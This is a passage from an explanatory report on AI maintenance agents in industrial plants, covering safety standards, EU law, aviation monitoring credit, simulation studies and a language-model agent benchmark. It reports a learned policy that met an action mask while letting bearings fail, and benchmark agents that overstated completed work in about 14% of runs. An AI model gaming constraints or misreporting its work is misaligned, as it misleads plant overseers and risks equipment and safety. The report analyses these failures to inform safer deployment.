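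The agent can help with the trip by drafting the test order, reminding people of the date and recording the result. It should have no write access to the trip's settings, bypasses or test dates. This restriction matters because rules can conflict, as when the safety design requires a test that stops the duty pump, but maintenance policy forbids stopping it while the standby is in the workshop. The agent should notice the conflict when someone books the standby's overhaul and propose another week. If it is too late for that, the responsible engineer can decide whether a short delay to the test is acceptable and what extra checks it needs.

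### Standards for AI in safety functions

IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning, and international standards bodies have begun to publish guidance on AI in safety systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes properties, risk factors and methods for three uses of AI. In the first, AI is part of a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when to trip the pump. In the second, a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls, as when a maintenance agent can switch pumps but a separate temperature trip protects them. In the third, AI helps develop a safety function. Letting the agent postpone the trip's proof test weakens the second arrangement, because the agent then affects the function that protects people from its mistakes.

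Nemko, a certification company, describes the technical report TR 5469 as informative guidance without mandatory requirements, so a plant can't demonstrate compliance by citing it. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. *Artificial intelligence*, a notice of the guidance part from the British standards body BSI, lists the same three uses. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026. The finished specification will be voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract relies on it.

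### Government advice on AI near the controls

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most directly relevant government guidance, but it is explicitly voluntary. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the document with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

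The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that with active control, a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. They are less concerned about systems that only make recommendations, which can go through the plant's existing change procedure. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because these models can invent plausible but false information.

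The network layout can enforce much of this. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent inbound access. An agent that reads exported vibration data and drafts work orders in the CMMS can work within this restriction, but one that switches pumps needs a path into the control network, which an attacker could also use. That risk is a reason to refuse an agent the authority to switch pumps, even if its decisions are good.

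CISA also advises plants to define when they will switch from the AI system back to conventional automation or manual work. For the pump, the trigger could be a week without valid vibration data, or more failures than the risk model predicted. A technician could then measure vibration with a handheld meter every fortnight. This fallback works only if the plant still has the meter and someone who knows how to use it. CISA warns that reliance on AI erodes such skills, and suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

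The guidance is weaker on the risks of maintenance. In its fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example lists premature replacement as the only risk of incorrect predictions. A missed failure would usually be more expensive and could be dangerous. Elsewhere, CISA tells operators to establish both false positive and false negative rates, so a plant that copies the example should add the risk of missed failures.

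### When EU law treats the agent as a safety component

Two EU laws are binding here. The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety components whose machine-learned behaviour can evolve. A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so a district-heating company's pumps may fall under it, while a factory's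 cooling-water pumps probably don't.

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the recitals, the provider determines the intended purpose, and a system does not have a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated product. The European Union also excluded systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, among other things, performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

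For an agent at the pump, the answer depends on what it is allowed to do:

| Task | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Drafts bearing repairs to reduce cost, with a separate trip in place | Probably not |
| Decides when to trip the pump to prevent a fire | Yes, by its purpose |
| Decides when technicians test the trip | Unclear; a malfunction could leave a dead trip undiscovered |

In the third case, a supplier could argue that the agent is a scheduling tool, not a component of the pump, and that nobody is in danger unless the trip also fails. A regulator could reply that the test's whole purpose is to discover a failed trip. The definition also mentions property, which raises doubt about how it applies to an agent's mistake that might wreck the pump without hurting anyone. The definition is too recent for practice to have settled these points. A plant can avoid the third case by giving the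 agent no authority over test dates.

### Logging, human oversight and the machinery route

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a bearing that lasts two years, because a decision in January to postpone a repair may explain a failure in December. The decision records described earlier should therefore last at least as long as the part and cover more than the Act requires.

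The Act's rules on human oversight also start with the design, which must let people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. It must also let them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night operator who is not allowed to reject a work order lacks that authority. The Omnibus did not change the articles on logging and oversight, but it changed when they apply and to which products.

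| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in heating supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components in products still directly under the AI Act, such as pressure equipment; new AI requirements for machinery are due by the same date |

Before the Omnibus, a machine with an AI safety component would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's product list, so only the Act's classification rule and a few other provisions now apply to it directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on logging and human oversight. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, concludes that manufacturers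 should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The Commission must carry over provisions on the design of the system, the manufacturer's quality management and logs, and monitoring and incident reporting after sale. These provisions do not include the AI Act's article on deployers, so a factory using such a machine may have no equivalent legal duty to appoint a competent overseer, though it would be wise to do so. The machine must still allow for oversight.

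The new Machinery Regulation also starts to apply about 18 months before the matching AI requirements for machinery have to apply. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the Regulation already requires that the machine can record data on safety-related decisions and that these data are kept for a year.

If a manufacturer follows a voluntary standard that has been officially referenced (a "harmonised" standard), its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on those for the AI Act. TR 5469 is not a harmonised standard, so following it does not create this presumption.

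A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A heating company that installs an agent in 2027 could therefore use it for years under the old rules. The article does not settle whether retraining the risk model is a significant change, so the company should ask its supplier before accepting an update.

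### What aviation asks before monitoring replaces an inspection

European law mostly regulates the agent as a product. Aviation regulators also consider whether an operator may replace an inspection with a monitoring system, a permission the industry calls maintenance credit. In advisory circular 43-218, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls a health-monitoring system "certified for credit" if it has design approval to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices. Its data or displayed status can then be the sole basis for deciding whether the monitored aircraft system is in a condition for safe operation.

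An operator needs authorisation before it can use such a programme to meet maintenance requirements, and the circular is guidance on how to obtain it. AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022), a trade-press report, describes the concept as end-to-end, covering the aircraft's systems, data transmission and the analysis, which often runs on the ground. Lougee's *HUMS* (2002) discusses similar elements in earlier FAA guidance for helicopter monitoring, including the consequences of a failure anywhere in the chain, the use of off-the-shelf ground computers, and validation of the algorithms and of the limits at which a part must be rejected.

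The same questions would be useful at the plant. Suppose a technician's regular inspection finds 90% of bearing defects in time, and a supplier offers a model that detects 95%. If usable data reach the model in 98% of cases and the planner acts on a warning in time in 95%, the whole chain catches only

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 88%.

Replacing the inspection would therefore make the plant slightly worse off. Keeping both would catch nearly 99% of defects, provided they miss different ones. The chain would have to catch 29 defects in a row just to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%. As with the calibration check, that evidence would have to come from a larger fleet or a test rig.

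The evidence required depends on the harm a missed defect could cause. SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, a voluntary industry document, provides a process and a checklist but doesn't set a universal threshold for sufficient evidence. The applicant and the regulator agree on the criticality and the safeguards. For the pump, one safeguard would be to keep the inspection but do it half as often, so that it could still find a defect the agent misses. An operator would need much stronger evidence where a missed defect could kill someone, as in the helicopter gearbox accidents discussed later.

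Regulators do grant this kind of credit. According to SAE, several engine and aircraft manufacturers have approval to use engine monitoring to extend inspection intervals and make fuller use of component lives. Each approval covers a specific monitoring function used for a specific purpose. A plant has no legal duty to work this way, but it could let the agent replace one inspection for one failure mode at a time. Evidence that the agent detects bearing wear would justify dropping a bearing inspection, while the seal inspection and the trip's proof test would continue as scheduled.

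## Offline and simulated experiments on rules combined with learned models

A plant needs evidence that an agent works before letting it replace an inspection. This evidence is easiest to get from recorded data and simulations, where an agent's mistake can't interrupt the cooling water and researchers can repeat the same failure under a different rule. Some of these experiments test whether rules improve failure predictions, while others test whether they lead to better repair decisions.

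### Rules that correct a prediction

Almeida, Pereira and Gonçalves, in *HyPredictor*, let three rules overrule a learned model. Their data come from the compressor of a metro train in Porto. They trained five algorithms that combine many decision trees, plus a sixth that takes a vote among four of them, to classify each reading as "failure" or "no failure". The rules then check the result against medians over 15 minutes:

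1. If the model predicts no failure but the oil is above 83 °C, change the prediction to failure.
2. If the model predicts failure but the oil is below 67.25 °C, change it to no failure.
3. If the model predicts no failure but the oil is above 75.65 °C and the differential pressure is above −0.02 bar, change it to failure.

Operators can also write their own rules, and a failure report from an operator triggers retraining. The published scores cover only the three built-in rules.

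The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of failure readings that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If 3.4% of readings belong to failures, a model that always raises the alarm has 100% recall but an F1 of only about 7%.

| Algorithm | F1 without rules | F1 with rules |
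|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 64.7% | 93.1% |
| LightGBM | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Vote among four algorithms | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| CatBoost | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| XGBoost | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| Gradient Boosting Machine | 89.6% | 90.2% |

The abstract reports gains of up to 28 points and a best hybrid F1 of 90%. Random Forest gained the 28 points, and the other five models gained between 0.1 and 1.5. The Gradient Boosting Machine scored the 90%, which was the lowest F1 of the six models with the rules added. Almeida and colleagues chose it for its recall of 92.2%, compared with 92.0% for XGBoost, a difference of about nine minutes of readings.

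Random Forest's gain came almost entirely from the second rule, the only one that can withdraw an alarm. The model's recall barely changed, but its precision rose from 50% to 95%. Based on the published percentages, false alarms fell from about 55 hours of readings to about three. The rule makes physical sense, because a compressor that has to make up for an air leak runs constantly and heats its oil. But it would also withdraw a correct alarm about a fault that leaves the oil cool. The test data start in June, so the experiment doesn't show whether 67.25 °C is also the right limit in January.

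The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) lists four failures, all air leaks, but only two fall in the test period, one lasting 52.5 hours in June and the other 4.5 hours in July. Almeida and colleagues also labelled the two hours before each failure as "failure", to give operators time to act, which brings the total to 61 hours. A model would have a recall of 91% if it recognised the whole June failure and only one hour of the July one. Even a model that missed all four hours of advance warning could reach 93%, more than any of the six achieved. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the system recognises a leak that has already started.

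Almeida and colleagues say that the rules come from expertise and experience, but not which data they used to set the thresholds. Limits such as 67.25 °C look fitted to readings. The test is fair if those readings came from before June. But someone who had already seen the June and July failures could easily have picked a limit just below the oil temperature during both, which would remove false alarms without losing a correct one. The results are consistent with either possibility. A clean test would set the thresholds using the April and May failures and not change them afterwards.

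### Rules learned from a failure detector

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) use rules to explain alarms instead of correcting them. They describe a train that entered the workshop after an alarm about its compressed-air unit, had the wrong part replaced, and came back a few hours later with the same problem. An alarm that identified the faulty part might have prevented this.

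Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress readings from normal operation and then reproduce them. It reproduces unfamiliar readings badly, so a large error suggests a fault. A second program learns if-then rules that predict the size of this error from the sensor readings. Large errors are rare, and the program would otherwise learn mainly about normal operation, so it receives unusual cases several times. For an error y, the number of copies is

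K = |y − mean| / standard deviation, rounded up.

An error 3.2 standard deviations from the mean therefore counts four times. Without the copies, the program learned four rules, none of which predicted an error above the alarm threshold of 2.57. With the copies, it learned six rules, two of which did. The average prediction error did not improve, even for the rare cases.

In three examples from a Porto train in 2022, the rules pointed to the correct cause. One alarm came with a rule about the pressure at a single valve, and the fault was in that valve's control. In another case, the train's own system did not alert the driver to an oil leak, and the motor seized. A short rule like the one about the valve is more useful in a workshop than a chart of SHAP values for every sensor.

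However, the rules did not reproduce the alarms they were supposed to explain. The detector's errors in the three examples were 3.83, 2.82 and 2.74, while the matching rules predicted 1.63, 1.52 and 1.61. All three predictions are below the threshold, so none of the rules would have raised the alarm. This is the weakness Rudin sees in explanations of black boxes. The rule can point the technician to a part, but she should not treat it as the reason for the alarm.

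Two members of the Porto group later criticised this approach. In *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025) found the earlier rules too complicated, partly because the program learned them from single seconds of data. Their version summarises each sensor's readings over 30-minute windows by their minimum, maximum, mean and variance. When the detector's estimated failure probability rises, the program looks for a rule that distinguishes the windows in that period from all earlier ones.

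On another recording, with one air leak and one oil leak, the autoencoder found both failures more than two hours before the train's low-pressure warning and gave no false alarms. A single rule did as well by reporting a failure if the air flow exceeded 9.58 cubic metres per hour at any time in the window. Jakobs and colleagues conclude that the dataset isn't very challenging and that complex networks are unnecessary when the train has an air flow meter. Because the meter is expensive and many trains lack it, the researchers also found rules based on oil temperature, motor current and compressor pressure.

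The flow threshold in their rules was 16.05 for the air leak alone, 16.18 for the oil leak alone and 9.58 for both. Each separated the data perfectly, so an engineer cannot tell from these two failures whether the limit for other trains should be 10 or 16. The autoencoder also gave many false alarms in first trials on the 2020 recording that Almeida and colleagues used, which has no flow meter data. A plant that is considering a neural network would do well to check first whether a single threshold on an existing sensor is enough.

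### Six bearings and one crew

Even with a prediction, a maintenance agent must still choose which machine to repair and when. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares methods for making that choice in a simulation of six bearings and one maintenance crew. The simulated bearings follow recordings of real bearings that ran to failure after 515 to 2,803 steps of ten seconds each. The crew can service at most one bearing per step. Each run lasts 8,000 steps, so every bearing fails unless the crew services it.

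Each step costs 1 for every running bearing, and a repair costs 25. The researchers vary the penalty for a failure from 100 to 10,000. A failed bearing stays out of service and costs nothing more.

The planning method searches 20 steps ahead with Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly extends the lowest-cost schedule found so far. Any schedule with a failure has infinite cost. The planner carries out the first action of the best schedule and then searches again. The baseline for comparison is a simple rule of servicing any bearing with less than 25% of its life left.

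The other two methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. DQN learns to estimate the long-run value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while PPO directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action. Lee and colleagues also trained both with a failure penalty ten times as large, and with an action mask that forbids doing nothing while any working bearing has under 25% of its life left. The table gives results for the version in which a repaired bearing repeats its original life.

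| Method | Cost at penalty 1,000 | Failures | Cost at penalty 10,000 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 49,176 | 0 | 49,176 | 0 |
| 25% rule | 231,336 | 0 | 231,336 | 0 |
| DQN | 13,534 | 6.0 | 66,856 | 5.7 |
| DQN, larger penalty in training | 13,534 | 6.0 | 65,744 | 4.7 |
| DQN, mask | 40,928 | 5.0 | 83,458 | 4.3 |
| PPO | 25,330 | 5.1 | 54,780 | 1.2 |
| PPO, larger penalty in training | 28,033 | 3.9 | 55,429 | 1.5 |
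| PPO, mask | 54,924 | 2.3 | 73,921 | 1.1 |

At a penalty of 1,000, DQN appears to be by far the cheapest method because it let all six bearings fail. Without repairs, the bearings run for 7,534 steps in total, so the cost is 7,534 plus six penalties. DQN's cost matches this exactly at every penalty up to 5,000.

Lee and colleagues suggest that DQN neglects failures because it discounts the future. It gives a cost t steps ahead a weight of 0.99^t, so a penalty of 10,000 that is 500 steps away counts as only about 66. They call this explanation plausible but unproven, and a discount factor of 0.999 changed little. For penalties up to 5,000, the simulation's costs are enough to explain the neglect. A running bearing costs 1 per step and a failed one costs nothing, so keeping even the longest-lived bearing running to the end costs about 5,245 more than letting it fail. Letting everything fail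 is therefore the lowest-cost policy at those penalties, and the researchers kept whichever trained version had the lowest cost. A real plant runs its pumps because it needs the water, so a simulation that counts the cost of running them but assigns no value to the water will favour agents that let pumps fail.

At 10,000, preventing failures is cheaper than allowing them, yet DQN still let nearly all the bearings fail. This is better evidence of a problem in the learning method. PPO came much closer to the planner's cost but still had about one failure per run.

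Lee and colleagues stress that the planner's zero failures are unsurprising, because they made failure infinitely expensive and gave the planner the bearings' true remaining lives. Its cost corresponds to 49 repairs, one more than the minimum. The planner needs 90 minutes of computing time per run, compared with about ten seconds for the trained programs, which the researchers count as a drawback. But a run contains 8,000 decisions, so each takes less than a second, which is fast enough for a weekly review, although the search would grow quickly with more machines.

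The result for the 25% rule is odd because a cost of 231,336 implies 7,639 repairs in 8,000 steps. A rule that repaired each bearing once as it fell below 25% would need about 65 repairs and cost about 49,600, less than 1% more than the planner. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that simple rules are expensive. With accurate life estimates, a simple rule could do almost as well as the planner and far better than either learned policy at high penalties.

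### A larger penalty or a mask

The larger training penalty had little effect. Penalties up to 5,000 changed nothing for DQN, but this was not a fair test because the researchers still selected and scored the trained programs at the original prices, which favour letting bearings fail. At 10,000, which is a fairer test, DQN's failures fell from 5.7 to 4.7 per run, while PPO's rose from 1.2 to 1.5. In the version with random lives after a repair, failures rose for both. All these changes are small compared with the variation between the three training runs.

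The mask usually reduced failures but raised costs. When lifetimes after a repair were random and the penalty was 10,000, it cut PPO's failures from 3.8 to 1.2 per run. Only one combination of method and penalty reached zero failures.

The mask left a loophole: it forced the crew to service a bearing, but not the one that was about to fail. DQN's cost with the mask at the lowest penalty was 33,703. This matches, to the unit, a policy in which the crew services the longest-lived bearing 853 times while the other five run to failure:

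| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Running the five bearings until they fail | 4,731 |
| Running the sixth bearing when it is not in service | 7,147 |
| 853 repairs at 25 each | 21,325 |
| Five failures at 100 each | 500 |
| Total | 33,703 |

The number of repairs is also consistent with this explanation. At least one of the five bearings that go on to fail is below 25% for 850 steps, and the sixth needs three more repairs later in the run. DQN's actions thus satisfied the rule at every step but defeated its purpose. A better rule would require the crew to service the bearing below the limit, starting with the one closest to failure if there are several. That would leave the learned model very little to decide in this simulation, but more at a plant where spare parts, production schedules and several crews affect the choice. Lee and colleagues did not test a formal shield, which would also have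 blocked any repair of the wrong bearing that made a failure unavoidable.

Even a well-written mask inherits the errors of the life estimate it uses. Suppose a new bearing will last R steps and the model estimates R̂. The mask takes effect when the estimated remaining life falls below 25%, which is at step 0.75R̂. This is too late if

0.75R̂ > R, or R̂ > 1.33R.

An estimate that is a third too high therefore disables the protection. For the bearing that lasts 515 steps, an estimate of 700 would trigger the mask at step 525, after the failure. If the plant knew only the average life of the six bearings, about 1,256 steps, the mask would first take effect at step 942, when four of the six had already failed. An estimate that is too low wastes money because the crew services healthy bearings.

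Lee and colleagues took the remaining lives from the true failure times, so their experiment contains no estimation errors. They acknowledge that real estimates are uncertain and that the effect of this uncertainty is still unknown. The planner's ban on failures is also only as reliable as its forecast of when they will happen, which covers only the next 20 steps.

### Which technician repairs which machine

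A mask causes less trouble when it depends on facts that the software can check. In *Maintenance optimization in Industry 4.0*, a thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Ruiz Rodríguez (2024) uses a mask to stop a reinforcement-learning program from assigning a technician who is already busy or a machine that is already under repair. The mask needs no forecast to rule out these impossible assignments.

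The thesis simulates a week in a factory, with a decision every hour. Machines break down at random, and technicians differ in how quickly they repair each fault. The thesis compares the learned policy with two fixed rules and a genetic algorithm. Both rules take the oldest fault first. One sends the first technician who is free, and the other sends whichever free technician is fastest at that repair. The genetic algorithm creates many possible schedules, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It can run as often as every hour or as rarely as once a day.

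In four invented scenarios that varied in how random breakdowns and repair times were, the learned policy had the shortest average repair time, at 4.0 to 4.9 hours, compared with 5.7 to 6.1 hours for the fixed rules. The genetic algorithm had a slightly higher uptime score than the learned policy in all four scenarios when it rescheduled every hour, but lost this advantage when it rescheduled only every four hours.

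Ruiz Rodríguez also built a scenario from ten years of maintenance records at Cebi, a manufacturer of electromechanical parts. The ranking changed:

| Method | Uptime score | Average repair | Computing time for one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 11.38 | 4.68 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| First free technician | 6.83 | 4.49 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| Fastest free technician | 5.52 | 2.62 hours | 0.2 seconds |
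| Genetic algorithm, hourly | 6.85 | 4.49 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Genetic algorithm, daily | 6.62 | 4.37 hours | 4 minutes |

The rule that sends the fastest technician had by far the shortest repairs but the lowest uptime score, so a plant that judged the methods by average repair time alone would choose the one with the worst uptime score. Ruiz Rodríguez suggests that the rule may give too little priority to rare but critical faults.

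Even in the Cebi scenario, the hourly genetic algorithm takes about a minute per decision, which is quick enough for an hourly schedule. The thesis describes it as too slow for real-time use on the available computer, but the algorithm's total computing time covers 168 decisions. The learned policy decides almost instantly but first needs 13 hours of training on four graphics processors. A factory that often changes its machines or staff might have to repeat that training, while the fixed rules would need no change.

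### What a simulator leaves out

Simulation lets researchers change one thing and hold everything else constant. Lee and colleagues could raise the failure penalty a hundredfold while keeping the bearings the same, which no plant could do. They could also run the same bearing with and without a repair. At a plant, once a bearing has been repaired, no one can observe what would have happened without the repair.

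The machines in these simulations are simpler than real ones. The six bearings wore out in 1.4 to 7.8 hours, whereas a pump bearing may last for years while its load, lubricant and surroundings change. In both simulations, repairs always succeed. For the Cebi scenario, Ruiz Rodríguez selected failure patterns in which parts wear out, and preferred those with short lives so that enough failures would occur within a simulated week. Most of Nowlan and Heap's aircraft items showed no such wear-out, so a policy that does well in such a simulated factory may do much worse on equipment that fails at random.

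Errors in work orders are particularly hard to detect in a simulation. The thesis calculates the time between failures from the dates on maintenance tickets. Suppose technicians file every second bearing failure under the wrong code. The average time between bearing failures then appears twice as long as it is, and the simulated bearings fail half as often as the real ones. A policy trained and tested in that simulation would score well, because the same error affects both steps. *Large Language Model Empowered Deep Reinforcement Learning to Support Prescriptive Maintenance* (Luo, 2025) avoids messy records by using fault reports that simulation software generated for a virtual drone assembly line. A language model turns these reports into inputs for a learned policy, and the average reward rises from 0.65 in earlier work to 0.82. But the language model never had to interpret a mechanic's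 shorthand or a report about the wrong machine.

Simulated workers also follow orders more reliably than real ones. The technicians in the Luxembourg thesis always accept the job, and the crew in the bearing study always services the bearing it is told to. At a plant, a planner may reject the order, postpone it or approve it without reading it. If crews carry out only 80% of repair orders on time, a policy that schedules every repair at the last safe moment will cause failures that never appeared in the simulation. The planning policy in the bearing study comes close to this, with only one repair more than the minimum.

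Rare failures are the hardest to simulate. A simulation can generate a million breakdowns, but only of the kinds built into it, and a million runs based on the same six bearings provide no more evidence about how bearings wear out than those six bearings do. Recorded data are also limited when they include few failures. A detector that catches both failures in a test set of two might still catch only 22% of failures in the long run, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.22²) of catching both.

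Developers can add some of these problems to the simulation and count the additional failures. For example, they could make the life estimates a third too long, report the standby pump as ready when it isn't, or leave one repair order in five undone. These tests would show which errors an agent can tolerate, but developers would need the plant's records and inspections to learn how common those errors are.

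## Benchmark tests of language-model agents on maintenance tasks

The simulated agents above chose from a short list of actions, such as which bearing to service. A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan steps and call tools. It starts from a question in ordinary words and must work out which data and calculations it needs. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The tasks use recorded data, so wrong answers do no harm.

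### Four specialists and 141 tasks

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 141 tasks about four chillers and two air handlers in a data centre. The team, mostly from IBM, spent 18 months writing the tasks with reliability engineers. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 FMEA entries and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. The researchers left gaps and flat stretches in the sensor data because most reflect how the machines ran.

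One task is to predict Chiller 9's energy consumption for the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller's power reading was zero from 20 to 25 April because it wasn't running. The correct response is therefore that the data don't support a forecast, and an agent that produces a plausible number fails.

Four specialist agents share the work. One retrieves sensor readings, one links failure modes to sensors, one makes forecasts and looks for anomalies, and one analyses work orders. Of the 141 tasks, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several.

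Patel and colleagues compare two ways of coordinating the specialists. With iterative tool use, a supervising agent calls one specialist, reads the result and then decides what to do next. With planning ahead, a planner writes out all the steps, a reviewer checks them, and the specialists carry them out. Suppose someone at the plant asks why the duty pump's vibration has risen, but some of the vibration data is missing. A supervising agent that finds the gap can look for another instrument, whereas specialists following a fixed plan go on to the analysis without the readings it needs.

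OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks with iterative tool use, the highest score of the seven models tested. When the models planned ahead, GPT-4.1 completed only 38%, and no model completed more than 46%. GPT-4.1's plans averaged 2.6 steps for tasks with one specialist and 2.9 for tasks with several, so they were barely longer for the harder tasks. The planner was told that plans usually have fewer than five steps, which may have kept them short. The low planning scores are therefore evidence against this planner more than against planning in general.

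The score also depends heavily on the software and instructions around the model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 59% of the tasks when the work was split between a supervisor agent and specialist agents, but 27% as a single agent with all the tools. On 65 of the simpler tasks, removing the worked examples from the prompt cut GPT-4.1's completion rate from 80% to about a third, and cut the rate for IBM's small Granite model from about 60% to 3%. These drops are a good reason to control prompts as strictly as engineering rules.

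Smaller models did well on some kinds of task and very badly on others. Granite, with 8 billion parameters, completed 19 of 23 time-series tasks and 18 of 22 failure-mode tasks, but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 7 of the 36. Patel and colleagues suggest using small models for sensing and diagnosis and a stronger one for planning and coordination. Work-order tasks are the closest to the decisions a maintenance agent makes, so the score on them is more relevant to a plant than the average.

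Results varied just as much between machines. Agents completed only 26.7% of 15 additional tasks the researchers wrote about the Porto metro compressor, the machine on which three temperature and pressure rules corrected a learned model. The agents were nearly perfect on 42 tasks from a system already in production.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI and its competitors have since released several newer generations of models, so the 65% is a poor guide to how an agent built on a current model would score. Patel and colleagues also tested a few newer models, including GPT-5, but only on how closely their plans matched a reference plan in wording and meaning. GPT-5 scored 0.54 out of 1, below a medium-sized Mistral model at 0.62. An agent with a different but equally good plan would lose points on this measure, so the score is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 could complete the tasks.

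### Agents that report success too early

An incomplete task is less of a problem if the agent reports it as incomplete. Patel and colleagues used an automated analysis to look for new kinds of failure in 881 records of agent runs. The analysis found that the agent overstated what it had completed in 122 runs (about 14%). The published figure of 23.8% must refer to a smaller total. In another 160 cases, the agent recovered badly from an error.

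Suppose an agent completes 65 of 100 tasks and wrongly claims to have completed 14 others. The planner then receives 79 reports of success, of which 14, or 18%, are false. The remedy is to check the result instead of the report. If the agent claims to have drafted an inspection order for the pump, a short program can look for the order in the CMMS.

In around 10% of the runs, an agent failed to ask for clarification when it should have. Patel and colleagues therefore let the specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions at any point. With this feature, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, or by about ten tasks. It then completed only one or two more tasks than GPT-4.1, which did not have the feature.

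The specialist agents sent their questions to the supervisor agent, never to a person. The gain probably came from details that the supervisor had and the specialists lacked, such as the name of the site. If a technician writes "check the pump" at a plant with two pumps, neither agent has the information to tell which one he means, so one of them has to ask him.

### A language model as judge

The completion rates also come from a language model, Llama 4 Maverick. For each task, Patel and colleagues gave it the question, a description of the expected behaviour, and the agent's reasoning and answer, and used it to assess whether the agent had completed the task, used the right data and produced a correct result. They ran this assessment five times on each answer and averaged the scores.

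The judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave verdicts that agreed about 97% of the time from run to run, but it could still be repeating the same mistake. It doesn't query the database itself, so it may miss an invented reading that fits the expected behaviour. It was also one of the seven models under test, and a judge may favour answers that resemble its own.

To validate the judge, four experts assessed a sample of 40 tasks. GPT-4.1, which the researchers considered for the role, agreed with the experts on 69% of judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Patel and colleagues chose Llama 4 Maverick because it agreed with the experts substantially better. They report kappas of 0.62 for task completion, 0.71 for the result and 0.79 for the data, but describe these as agreement among the experts. It is therefore unclear how closely Llama 4 Maverick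 matched the experts.

An imperfect judge can give a fairly accurate average and still be unreliable on single answers. Suppose an agent really completes 60% of its tasks, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The reported score is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%,

which is close to the truth. But 8 of every 62 answers that pass, or 13%, are wrong. Such a judge would be good enough to compare two versions of an agent, but not to approve a single work order for the pump.

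### Asking the model for a query instead of an answer

Some of the benchmark's tasks are hard for a language model because of how the data are stored. For example, to find how many events a chiller had in 2019, an agent that reads documents must find and count every relevant record. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, moved the same data into a knowledge graph of 12,647 linked items. As with a decision table, the work is then split between the model and ordinary software. The language model writes a database query, the database does the counting, and the model puts the result into words.

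They used 139 tasks from an earlier release of the benchmark:

| Method | Score | Who or what scored it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 works from documents | 65% | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
| GPT-4 writes queries | 82% | Pass/fail program |
| GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 writes queries | 83% | Pass/fail program |
| Hand-written handlers, no language model | 99% | Pass/fail program |
| GPT-4.1 writes queries, scored again | 71% | GPT-4o as judge |

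Mandarapu and Kunkunuru emphasise the rise from 65% to 82–83%, but different scorers produced those figures. When they applied the benchmark's own criteria, GPT-4.1 reached 71%, a gain of about six points, though the judge was still a different model. They also say the gain was for the same model, GPT-4, whereas *AssetOpsBench* reports the 65% for GPT-4.1.

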